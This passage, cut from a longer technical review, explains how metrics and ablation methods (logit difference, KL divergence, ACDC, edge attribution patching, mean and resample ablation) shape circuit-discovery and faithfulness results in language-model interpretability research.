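| A patch sets all logits to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The normalised logit difference scores every patch as recovering half of the clean behaviour. But the patch in the last row has restored nothing, since the model no longer distinguishes between any tokens. Nanda warns of this case, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that it can happen whenever a patch damages the model indiscriminately. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so general damage tends to suppress the wrong answer most.

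The probability of 0.33 in the last row is high only because the example has three tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, it would be 0.00002, and the damage would be obvious. Probability can also mislead when it rises. In the third row, the logit of "Mary" is the same as in the corrupted run, but its probability has almost tripled because "John" no longer takes most of the total. The log-probability rises for the same reason. The patch may have restored a component that suppresses the wrong name, or it may have damaged whatever produced that name, and neither metric can distinguish the two.

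For factual recall, Nanda suggests using a wrong answer that is not the answer to the corrupted prompt. In the earlier example, the clean prompt asks about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one about the Colosseum. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" rises even if a patch only damages the prediction of "Rome". That damage should have little effect on the difference between "Paris" and "Berlin", because neither city is the answer to the corrupted prompt. If this second difference rises sharply, the patch has probably carried over information about Paris. The Mary and John prompt has no equally good third name, because any other name would be absent from the text.

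When a question has several wrong answers, researchers can compare the right answer with a group of answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* used multiple-choice questions with four options. It measured the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four, so a component could score well by lowering the logits of the wrong options. It also checked whether the patch gave the correct option the highest logit. A patch that left all four options with equal logits would fail this second test.

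### When probability is the better choice

The logit difference ignores every token except the two being compared, which is useful for studying how a model chooses between names. Probability and rank are more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the model would write "Mary" at all, because a circuit could reproduce the full logit difference while giving most of its probability to "the".

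Probability is also easier to use when many answers are correct, because the probabilities of the correct answers add up to the total chance that the model answers correctly. Sums of logits have no such meaning, and they depend on how many tokens are in each set. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a probability metric and a logit metric for subject-verb agreement. The first subtracts the total probability of the plural verbs from that of the singular verbs, and the second does the same with their logits.

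Averaging the logits instead of adding them removes the dependence on the size of the sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living things from objects, tested several versions of this metric. Its main candidate was the average logit of the words for living things minus the average for the words for objects. It also tried averaging probabilities, and averaging only the highest-scoring words in each set in case many irrelevant words with low logits were hiding the signal. It chose the full average of the logits, which was stable across models, because the probability scores fell within too narrow a range.

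The average still gives every word equal weight. If a patch raises the logit of a very unlikely word by 5, the score changes as much as it would for a likely word, although the model's output barely changes. Total probability has the opposite bias, since it depends mostly on the few most likely words. A compromise is the logarithm of the ratio between the two total probabilities, which equals the ordinary logit difference when each set contains one token. It gives more weight to likely words and has no floor at zero, but it ignores every token outside the two sets.

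In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues chose metrics separately for a dozen tasks. The table shows some of their choices.

| Task | Answers to compare | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | One name and another | Suitable | Suitable |
| Gendered pronoun | "he" and "she" | Suitable | Suitable |
| Simple agreement | "is" and "are" | Suitable | Suitable |
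| Agreement with many verbs | About 1,100 pairs of singular and plural forms | Approximate | Suitable, added up over each set |
| Greater-than | Numbers above the start year and all others | Approximate | Suitable, added up over each set |
| Country of a capital | One country and another | Suitable, first token only | Suitable, first token only |

For greater-than, the approximate logit difference compares only two numbers. If the start year is 1732, these are 33, the smallest correct answer, and 01. The score does not include the numbers from 34 to 99, even though the model might give most of them a higher probability than 33. A component that raises only the logits of 34 to 99 would leave the score unchanged.

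The first-token rule applies to answers such as "Turkmenistan", which the model splits into several tokens. With this rule, the test needs only a single run but measures only the beginning of the answer. If the names of two countries started with the same token, their logit difference would be zero regardless of what the model had learned.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. The logit difference is unbounded, so a few prompts with very large values can dominate an average. Zhang and colleagues report probability as an additional metric when tokens outside the comparison receive a large share of the total probability.

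### What to report

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating many metrics for every patching experiment, since this takes very little compute compared with running the model. They suggest a table with one row for each experiment and one column for each metric. If all the metrics agree, the evidence is stronger than from any one alone. At least one metric should be continuous and roughly linear in the logits, such as the logit difference.

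That table should include the separate logits of the right and wrong answers. They show whether a patch raised the logit for "Mary", lowered the one for "John" or moved both, any of which can produce the same logit difference. Separate log-probabilities also help, but the log-probability of "Mary" can rise because other tokens have lost probability, so researchers need both logits and log-probabilities to distinguish a direct gain from a change elsewhere in the vocabulary.

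Some questions are best answered with a metric inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of measuring a name mover head's attention to the correct name. To find the components that control this head, a researcher can patch earlier components and record how its attention changes. This measurement leaves out the effects of other heads on the final logits.

Papers that report normalised scores should also report the raw clean and corrupted scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested the greater-than task on Pythia-160M, the normalised scores went above 1.5 and below −0.5, though they should normally stay between 0 and 1. This happened with every method they used to rank the attention heads, and with random rankings too. They attributed it to the small gap between the clean and corrupted scores. The same task gave stable results on GPT-2 small, so researchers need to check the raw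 scores for each model.

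## Automated search: matching the model or maximising the score, 2023 to 2025

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, deciding after each patching experiment which heads to examine next. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, far too many to examine this way. From 2023, researchers wrote algorithms that choose the circuit, given the prompts, a metric and a setting that controls the circuit's size. This made the choice of metric even more important, because an algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including results that a person may notice make no sense.

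### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the repeated patching in a typical circuit study. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works as follows:

1. Start with the whole model as the circuit, and save all its activations on the corrupted prompts.
2. Go to the output and list the connections that lead into it, starting with those from the latest layers.
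3. Replace what one connection carries with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how much worse the metric gets.
4. If it gets worse by less than a threshold, τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat this for every connection into that component, then move back to the next component, until the search reaches the input.

Suppose the circuit's error is 0.20 and the threshold τ is 0.05. If removing a connection raises the error to 0.21, the connection stays out. If removing the next one raises it to 0.35, that connection goes back in. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

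Each test runs on a circuit that has already lost some connections, so the result depends on which ones were removed earlier. On one task, Conmy and colleagues found that changing the order of the tests changed the final circuit. A search on the Mary and John task took 8 minutes on one graphics processor, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

### Circuits that score higher than the model

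Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5, or 167% of the model's score. An algorithm that maximises the logit difference will select this circuit over one with both kinds of head, even though the negative heads are part of how the model produces its answer.

These percentages usually come from a normalised version of faithfulness. Let F(M) be the full model's average score, F(C) the circuit's, and F(∅) the score of the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated:

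faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

In the example, if the empty circuit scores 0, the result is (5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1.67. A value of 1 means the circuit and the model have the same average score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the value exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the model and is negative when the circuit scores lower than the empty circuit.

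Conmy and colleagues saw this happen when they ran searches on the Mary and John task with the logit difference as the metric. Some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. None of these searches identified the negative heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, at any threshold.

Conmy and colleagues found that penalising any distance between the circuit's logit difference and the model's was unstable. During one search with an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was 3.55. When a circuit scores higher than the model, removing a helpful connection can bring the two scores closer. For example, if the model scores 3 and the circuit 5, the search will discard a connection that adds 1 to the circuit's score, because 4 is closer to 3, but it will keep the same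 connection if the circuit scores 3.

### KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues instead recommended KL divergence, which compares the model's and the circuit's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With p(M) for the model's probability of a token and p(C) for the circuit's,

KL = sum over all tokens of p(M) × ln( p(M) / p(C) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. ACDC removes a connection if doing so raises the average KL divergence over the prompts by less than the threshold τ.

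The next table applies the formula to the three-token example. The other rows show what a circuit might output when different parts of the model are removed.

| Output | Mary | the | John | Logit difference | Share of model's score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| No negative heads | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 167% | 0.30 |
| Some helpful heads missing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.47 |
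| Only "the" changes | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 0.46 |

KL divergence penalises a circuit for scoring too high or too low. It also doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so researchers can use it on any next-token task.

Using KL divergence doesn't fully prevent the instability, however. If a circuit gives "Mary" a logit of 7, removing a connection that contributes 1 lowers the KL divergence from 0.30 to 0.09, so ACDC would discard that connection even if the full model relies on it. The case for KL divergence therefore depends partly on how well it worked in experiments.

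The last row of the table shows a drawback of KL divergence. The circuit prefers "Mary" over "John" exactly as much as the model does, yet its KL divergence is almost as high as that of the circuit that lacks helpful heads. A search that uses KL divergence may therefore keep components that affect only "the" and play no part in the choice between the names. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small gives about half its probability to tokens other than the two names, so the circuit has to reproduce a lot of variation unrelated to that choice.

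One of Conmy and colleagues' searches may show this drawback. With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but neither of the two negative heads. With a threshold of about 0.004, it kept 443 connections, which involved both negative heads but also many heads outside the known circuit. Some of these extra heads may affect unrelated tokens, while others may contribute to the task in ways that Wang and colleagues missed.

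### How the metrics compared

To compare metrics, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and checked the connections it kept against circuits researchers had found by hand. They summarised the results as an area under a curve, where 1 means the search perfectly separates the known circuit from the rest of the model and 0.5 is about what random selection would achieve.

| Task | KL divergence | The task's own metric |
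|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Python docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Each task's own metric was the logit difference for the names and docstring tasks, and the probability difference for the greater-than task. KL divergence did much better than these metrics on two tasks and about equally well on the third. The handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, since the researchers who found them often reported gaps in their understanding.

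A metric can look better at a single threshold than across all of them. Conmy and colleagues used the probability difference to find their best-known result, a greater-than circuit whose 68 connections all appear in the handmade circuit. Across all thresholds, though, the probability difference did no better than chance.

They describe the docstring task as the exception to the success of KL divergence, although the areas in the table are nearly equal. The difference is clearer in the individual circuits:

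| Docstring circuit | Connections | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Search with KL, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Search with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Search with logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Handmade circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The 34-connection circuit closely resembles the handmade one, but both rank a wrong argument name above the right one. So a search can recover almost exactly the components researchers expected and still produce a circuit that fails at the task. The search with the logit difference found a circuit that does the task with far fewer connections than the 258-connection circuit. But the circuits differ in size as well as in the metric used to find them, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

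### Estimating patches from gradients

ACDC runs the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient, which is how fast the metric changes as an activation changes. A single backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the gradients for every activation.

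Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies this slope by the size of the change that a real patch would make:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient on the clean run

Suppose a connection carries the value 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in that value. The estimated effect of the patch is (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.2. Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. The circuit then consists of the connections with the largest absolute scores, so it can include connections that strongly lower the logit difference.

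The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between the two activations. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches and were typically about twice the size of those effects. Yet EAP recovered the handmade circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Its speed also makes it useful as a first step. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the connections EAP selected worked better than EAP alone.

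EAP cannot use KL divergence. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the circuit's logit for a token is

p(C) − p(M)

On the clean run nothing has been removed, so the circuit is still the full model and the two give every token the same probability. KL divergence is at its minimum there, so every slope is zero. EAP would therefore give every connection a score of zero, including those that the model cannot do without.

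Syed and colleagues got around the problem by using the logit difference and the other task metrics. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a way to keep KL divergence by measuring the slope at other points. They blended the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps:

blend k = corrupted + (k / 5) × (clean − corrupted), for k = 1 to 5

They replaced the single gradient in EAP with the average of the gradients at the five blends. The fifth blend is the clean prompt, where the slope of the KL divergence is still zero, but the other four can give non-zero slopes. This version is called EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It can also help with other metrics, such as the logit difference, which may be flat near the clean prompt and steep further away.

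Hanna and colleagues measured the circuits' normalised faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used the corrupted run as the empty circuit, since replacing every connection with its corrupted value gives the same output as running the corrupted prompt.

With the task metrics, EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. When the task was to name a capital's country, its circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. On the Mary and John task, both methods' scores levelled off at about 0.6, while the score for real patching with the logit difference quickly passed 0.8.

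The sixth task was to name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". With KL divergence, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, which was better than any circuit based on real patching. Hanna and colleagues warned that the circuit might have scored this well because it lacked important heads that work against the right answer. Ranking connections one at a time by KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the finished circuit matches the model, and Hanna and colleagues measured the finished circuits only with the task metric.

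### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many search methods, but researchers had tested them on different tasks and with different definitions of faithfulness. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) was introduced to compare them under the same conditions. It has four tasks, and each prompt comes with a fixed set of corrupted versions, called counterfactual inputs.

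| Task | Example | One corrupted version |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Nick and John are together, and Nick offers a nail to | Bob makes the offer |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | The sum of 42 and 29 is: |
| Colour questions, four options | A box is brown. What color is a box? | The right option has a different letter |
| School science questions, four options | How does a tiger get stripes? | The right option has a different letter |

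Mueller and colleagues kept the corrupted prompts fixed because these largely define the task. They used GPT-2 small and three newer models, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They tested the searches only where a model could do the task. GPT-2 small, for instance, could not do the colour task, answering only 6% of the questions correctly. On the name task, Llama-3.1 produced the right name only 71% of the time but always ranked it above the other name, which is what the logit difference measures.

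According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate score for each goal. Both use normalised faithfulness, f, with the logit difference as the metric, and measure it for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections:

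- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have the same f at every size. If f is 1.67, the CPR is 1.67 and the CMD is 0.67. If f is 0.33, the CPR falls to 0.33 but the CMD is still 0.67, because both values of f are equally far from 1. A method whose circuits always match the model has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

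The way of selecting connections differs too. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the connections with the highest positive scores. For CMD, they kept those with the largest scores in either direction, so that harmful connections could enter the circuit. The two numbers for one method can therefore describe different circuits. These are some of the results for the name task in GPT-2 small:

| Search method | CPR | CMD |
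|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Real patching of each connection | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Trained mask | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The trained mask gives each connection an adjustable weight. An algorithm tunes these weights to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the full model low. The resulting circuits match the model about as well as EAP-IG's, but their CPR is only about half as high. The lower CPR is a fault only if the goal is to find the components that raise the score. The highest CPR in the study was 3.20, for EAP-IG on the name task in Gemma-2, so these circuits averaged more than three times the full model's normalised score.

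EAP-IG did best on average by both measures. Real patching, which EAP-IG approximates, was less reliable. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, real patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for real patching because it is slow. They also note that real patching tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

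Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections, and only a twentieth comes from those with less than 5%, which a person might be able to interpret. A method could have an f of only 0.4 for every circuit below 5% and still get a CMD of about 0.03 if its larger circuits were perfect. The random circuits show the same effect. Their CPR of 0.25 is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half of the connections, and f then rose in a straight line to the full model's value.

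Later in 2025, three teams entered new search methods in a competition based on the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). One team averaged the scores from several methods and raised the CPR for the name task in GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts, since these might help on some prompts and hurt on others. It achieved some of the lowest CMDs, including 0.01 on the name task in Qwen-2.5. But its CMD on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

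All the EAP methods need corrupted prompts, which take effort to write and affect which circuit is found. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed searching instead for gradient patterns that stay the same across paraphrases of a prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their method performed about as well as the EAP methods or better. But to evaluate it, they still replaced the selected components' activations with values from corrupted prompts.

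## How the method of removal changes the task, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can score a whole model with just prompts, answers and a metric. To score a circuit, they also have to ablate the rest of the model, which they can do in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation could turn a good score into a bad one. They concluded that the ablation is part of the task, because it determines how much of the model's computation the circuit has to account for.

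### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP layers, or single neurons |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit |
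| Direction | Remove information from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made all six choices the same way. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, while Conmy and colleagues' ACDC replaced single connections with their values from corrupted prompts.

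Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Direction and set together determine what counts as a good result. In the usual faithfulness test, information from the clean prompt travels only through the circuit. In another test, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's clean activations. Either test succeeds if the output matches the full model's, but in the second, the restored information can also travel along connections outside the circuit.

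### What each replacement leaves in place

Suppose a head outputs a single number. It is 10 whenever a name should come next, plus 2 if the name is "Mary" or minus 2 if it is "John". On a prompt that should end in "Mary", the output is 12.

| Replacement | Output | A name comes next | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Kept | Mary |
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed |
| Average over name prompts | 10 | Kept | Removed |
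| Value from a prompt that ends in "John" | 8 | Kept | Changed to John |

Resample ablation, the last method, removes only what varies between the prompts, as mean ablation does. The circuit therefore needs only the components that determine which name the model predicts. Under zero ablation, it must also contain the components that make the model predict a name rather than some other word.

Wang and colleagues pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant. They found that zeroing heads gave noisy results. Zeroing can also make unimportant heads look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, tested a comparison set of heads in a Llama model. This set kept a high share of the accuracy on several languages when the other heads were set to zero, yet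 removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that the model had redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads had removed interference.

Resample ablation has the opposite problem, because it inserts a specific wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation. This does not refute the researchers who found it, since they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit.

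Averaging many resampled runs would cancel the push towards any one answer, but it would still differ from mean ablation. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of the reference prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares that number. Mean ablation inserts 0, which squares to 0, while resample ablation inserts 1 or −1, which both square to 1.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

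a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss over the task's prompts

The optimal constant does the least damage on average of any replacement that ignores the prompt, so any extra damage from another such replacement must come from spoofing. On the Mary and John task, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage recorded with these three standard methods is an effect of the inserted value. However, Li and Janson fit the constant to the task's own prompts, so it can still carry information those prompts share, including that a name comes next.

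### The 87% score under other methods

The best-known faithfulness score is the 87% for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues repeated the test and varied it:

| Variation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Resample from single prompts instead of using averages | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |
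| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Higher |

The change to edges matters most for the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. That test left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues report in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about their results on the forum LessWrong, that ablating the edges instead gave an average close to 150%. The circuit as described therefore produces a much larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the model does.

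The number of reference prompts had a surprisingly large effect on the score. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%, and the score rose steadily as more were added. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few prompts is still biased toward particular wrong names, while an average over many removes the names as intended.

The circuit also recovered more of the logit difference when the giver's name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than when the receiver's did. The original test mixed both orders, so the 87% figure did not show this difference.

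Averaging can change a score even when the outputs stay the same. Suppose the task has two prompts:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which here gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging, which the LessWrong post calls "the more natural metric", gives 137.5%. Prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero can easily distort this second average. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt gets 10,000%. Some of the real prompts exceeded 10,000%, and a few of these can dominate an average.

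Dividing the averages avoids this but lets errors on different prompts cancel out. In the example, the circuit is 1 too low on prompt A and 0.5 too high on prompt B, an average error of 0.75, yet the two means differ by only 0.25. Miller and colleagues found that the real scores varied widely across prompts, with few near 100%. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so they advise researchers to report the worst cases as well as the mean.

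The docstring circuit was just as sensitive to the method, but its score did not always move in the same direction. Its original test gave an accuracy of 58%, close to the full model's 56%. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted it to its stated token positions, whereas the Mary and John circuit's score fell when they ignored the positions. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit did much better when they used averages than when they resampled. Researchers therefore cannot correct an old score by assuming that one method is always stricter.

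### One connection and two correct circuits

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny transformer whose weights come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a model that carries it out exactly. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

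The attention head in the second layer uses its connection from the input only for the position of each character. These positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy and the output does not change. Zero ablation deletes the information, and the model fails. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the program, the prompts and the metric are the same.

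Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three search algorithms. They defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation. But the algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, so leaving out the position connection counted as a mistake. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

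This weakens comparisons that score search methods such as ACDC against handmade circuits. Researchers found those circuits with several kinds of ablation, so a low score can mean that the algorithm searched badly or that it used a different ablation.

### Tests against chance

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues built statistical tests for this and applied them to six circuits: two compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

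- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, and lower on the other half.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining score no longer varies with the full model's score from prompt to prompt.
- Minimality: removing any connection changes the score more than removing at least 90% of connections added to the circuit at random.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
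|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled models (two) | Same score by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues' result for the docstring circuit is unclear. They list the circuit as minimal in their main results, but state in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. They could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

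A circuit would fail the equivalence test completely if it scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but would pass if it scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest. Shi and colleagues therefore added two more flexible tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The circuits for the Mary and John task and the greater-than task were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the model, so their scores are not due to luck.

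The other flexible test removes the circuit and compares the damage with that from removing a random circuit. For the Mary and John and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit changed the score more than removing the entire model did. This happened when Shi and colleagues inserted activations from prompts with swapped words, but not when they used zero ablation. Spoofing may explain the result, because a model gives the swapped prompt's output when all its activations come from that prompt, but has to combine information from two conflicting prompts when only the circuit is replaced.

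The type of ablation also complicates the comparison between circuits. The induction circuit, which completes a repeated sequence such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", did best of the four. But Shi and colleagues tested it with zero ablation, because researchers had used that method to find it, and tested the other three with swapped words. The induction circuit also comes from a model with only two layers.

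### When the choice matters less

Some later experiments gave similar results whichever replacement the researchers used. Li and Subramani removed circuits from five models on six tasks and measured how far accuracy dropped. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. After they subtracted the damage from removing random components of the same kind, the circuits accounted for an average of 56% of the models' accuracy with zero ablation and 59% with mean ablation.

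Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the backup name movers using zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise as replacements. Their method ranked a backup head above another head 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the replacement. Ordinary ablation of one head at a time varied more, doing so 60% of the time with zeros and 75% with averages.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made the most systematic check, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the logit difference between "various" and "successful" changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word is a correct answer, so the task is only to explain the change. They selected up to 12 of the model's 384 heads for each of four orderings of the letters, then kept each set fixed while they tried eight combinations of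 ablation and patching.

They scored removal as the share of the change that disappears when they ablate the heads. If the change is 2 and falls to 0.4, the score is 0.8. Recovery measures how closely patching the heads with values from the other letter count reproduces the change. A score of 1 means that ablation removes the whole change, or that patching reproduces it exactly.

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
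|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had a substantial effect under every combination, so their importance does not depend on one kind of replacement. But whether a set passes can still depend on the method. Li and colleagues selected the heads using thresholds of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery, and none of the four sets met the removal threshold under all combinations.

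These three studies ablate a small part of the model and leave the rest running normally. A faithfulness test instead replaces nearly everything outside a small circuit, so many more inserted values can cause damage. Consistent with this, *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to perform a behaviour with fewer connections, reports that circuits which worked under several kinds of ablation generally kept most of the model.

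### Whether it is enough to state the method

A reader of the LessWrong post argued in a comment that if a question is clear enough, there is a correct ablation for it. The reader's example was using zero ablation to find out how a model produces a behaviour from scratch. The post's author agreed, and replied that this was what the paper meant by saying that the ablation determines the task. On this view, a circuit's scores under different ablations don't contradict each other, because they measure performance on different tasks.

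The argument works well for some of the six choices. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, they should ablate edges at those positions, as Miller and colleagues recommend. The argument works less well for the replacement value. As another commenter pointed out, "mean ablation" is an incomplete description without the prompts used to compute the average, because an average over general web text would remove the information that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does. Miller and colleagues also saw no clear reason to prefer averages to resampling in a given experiment, although the choice can change the result dramatically. Zero ablation may fit the question about producing a behaviour from scratch, but much of the damage it causes can still come from spoofing.

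Stating the method at least limits the claim. *Circuit Condensation* uses resample ablation for every circuit it compares, and says that its circuits need not work when all other activity is set to zero. It also reports that under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. Readers can therefore compare the sizes of these circuits under resample ablation, but cannot assume that the same connections would be enough under another method.

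## Whether one task uses one mechanism, 2024 to 2026

A circuit search usually scores each connection by its average effect over a dataset and returns one circuit for all the prompts. Rai and colleagues point out that this assumes, without testing it, that the model handles every prompt in the same way. If the model uses two mechanisms, the average can hide both. Suppose half of the prompts are of kind A and half of kind B, and four connections have these effects on the logit difference:

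| Connection | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A search that keeps two connections chooses the first and second, although no prompt depends on both. It drops the fourth, which matters on every prompt.

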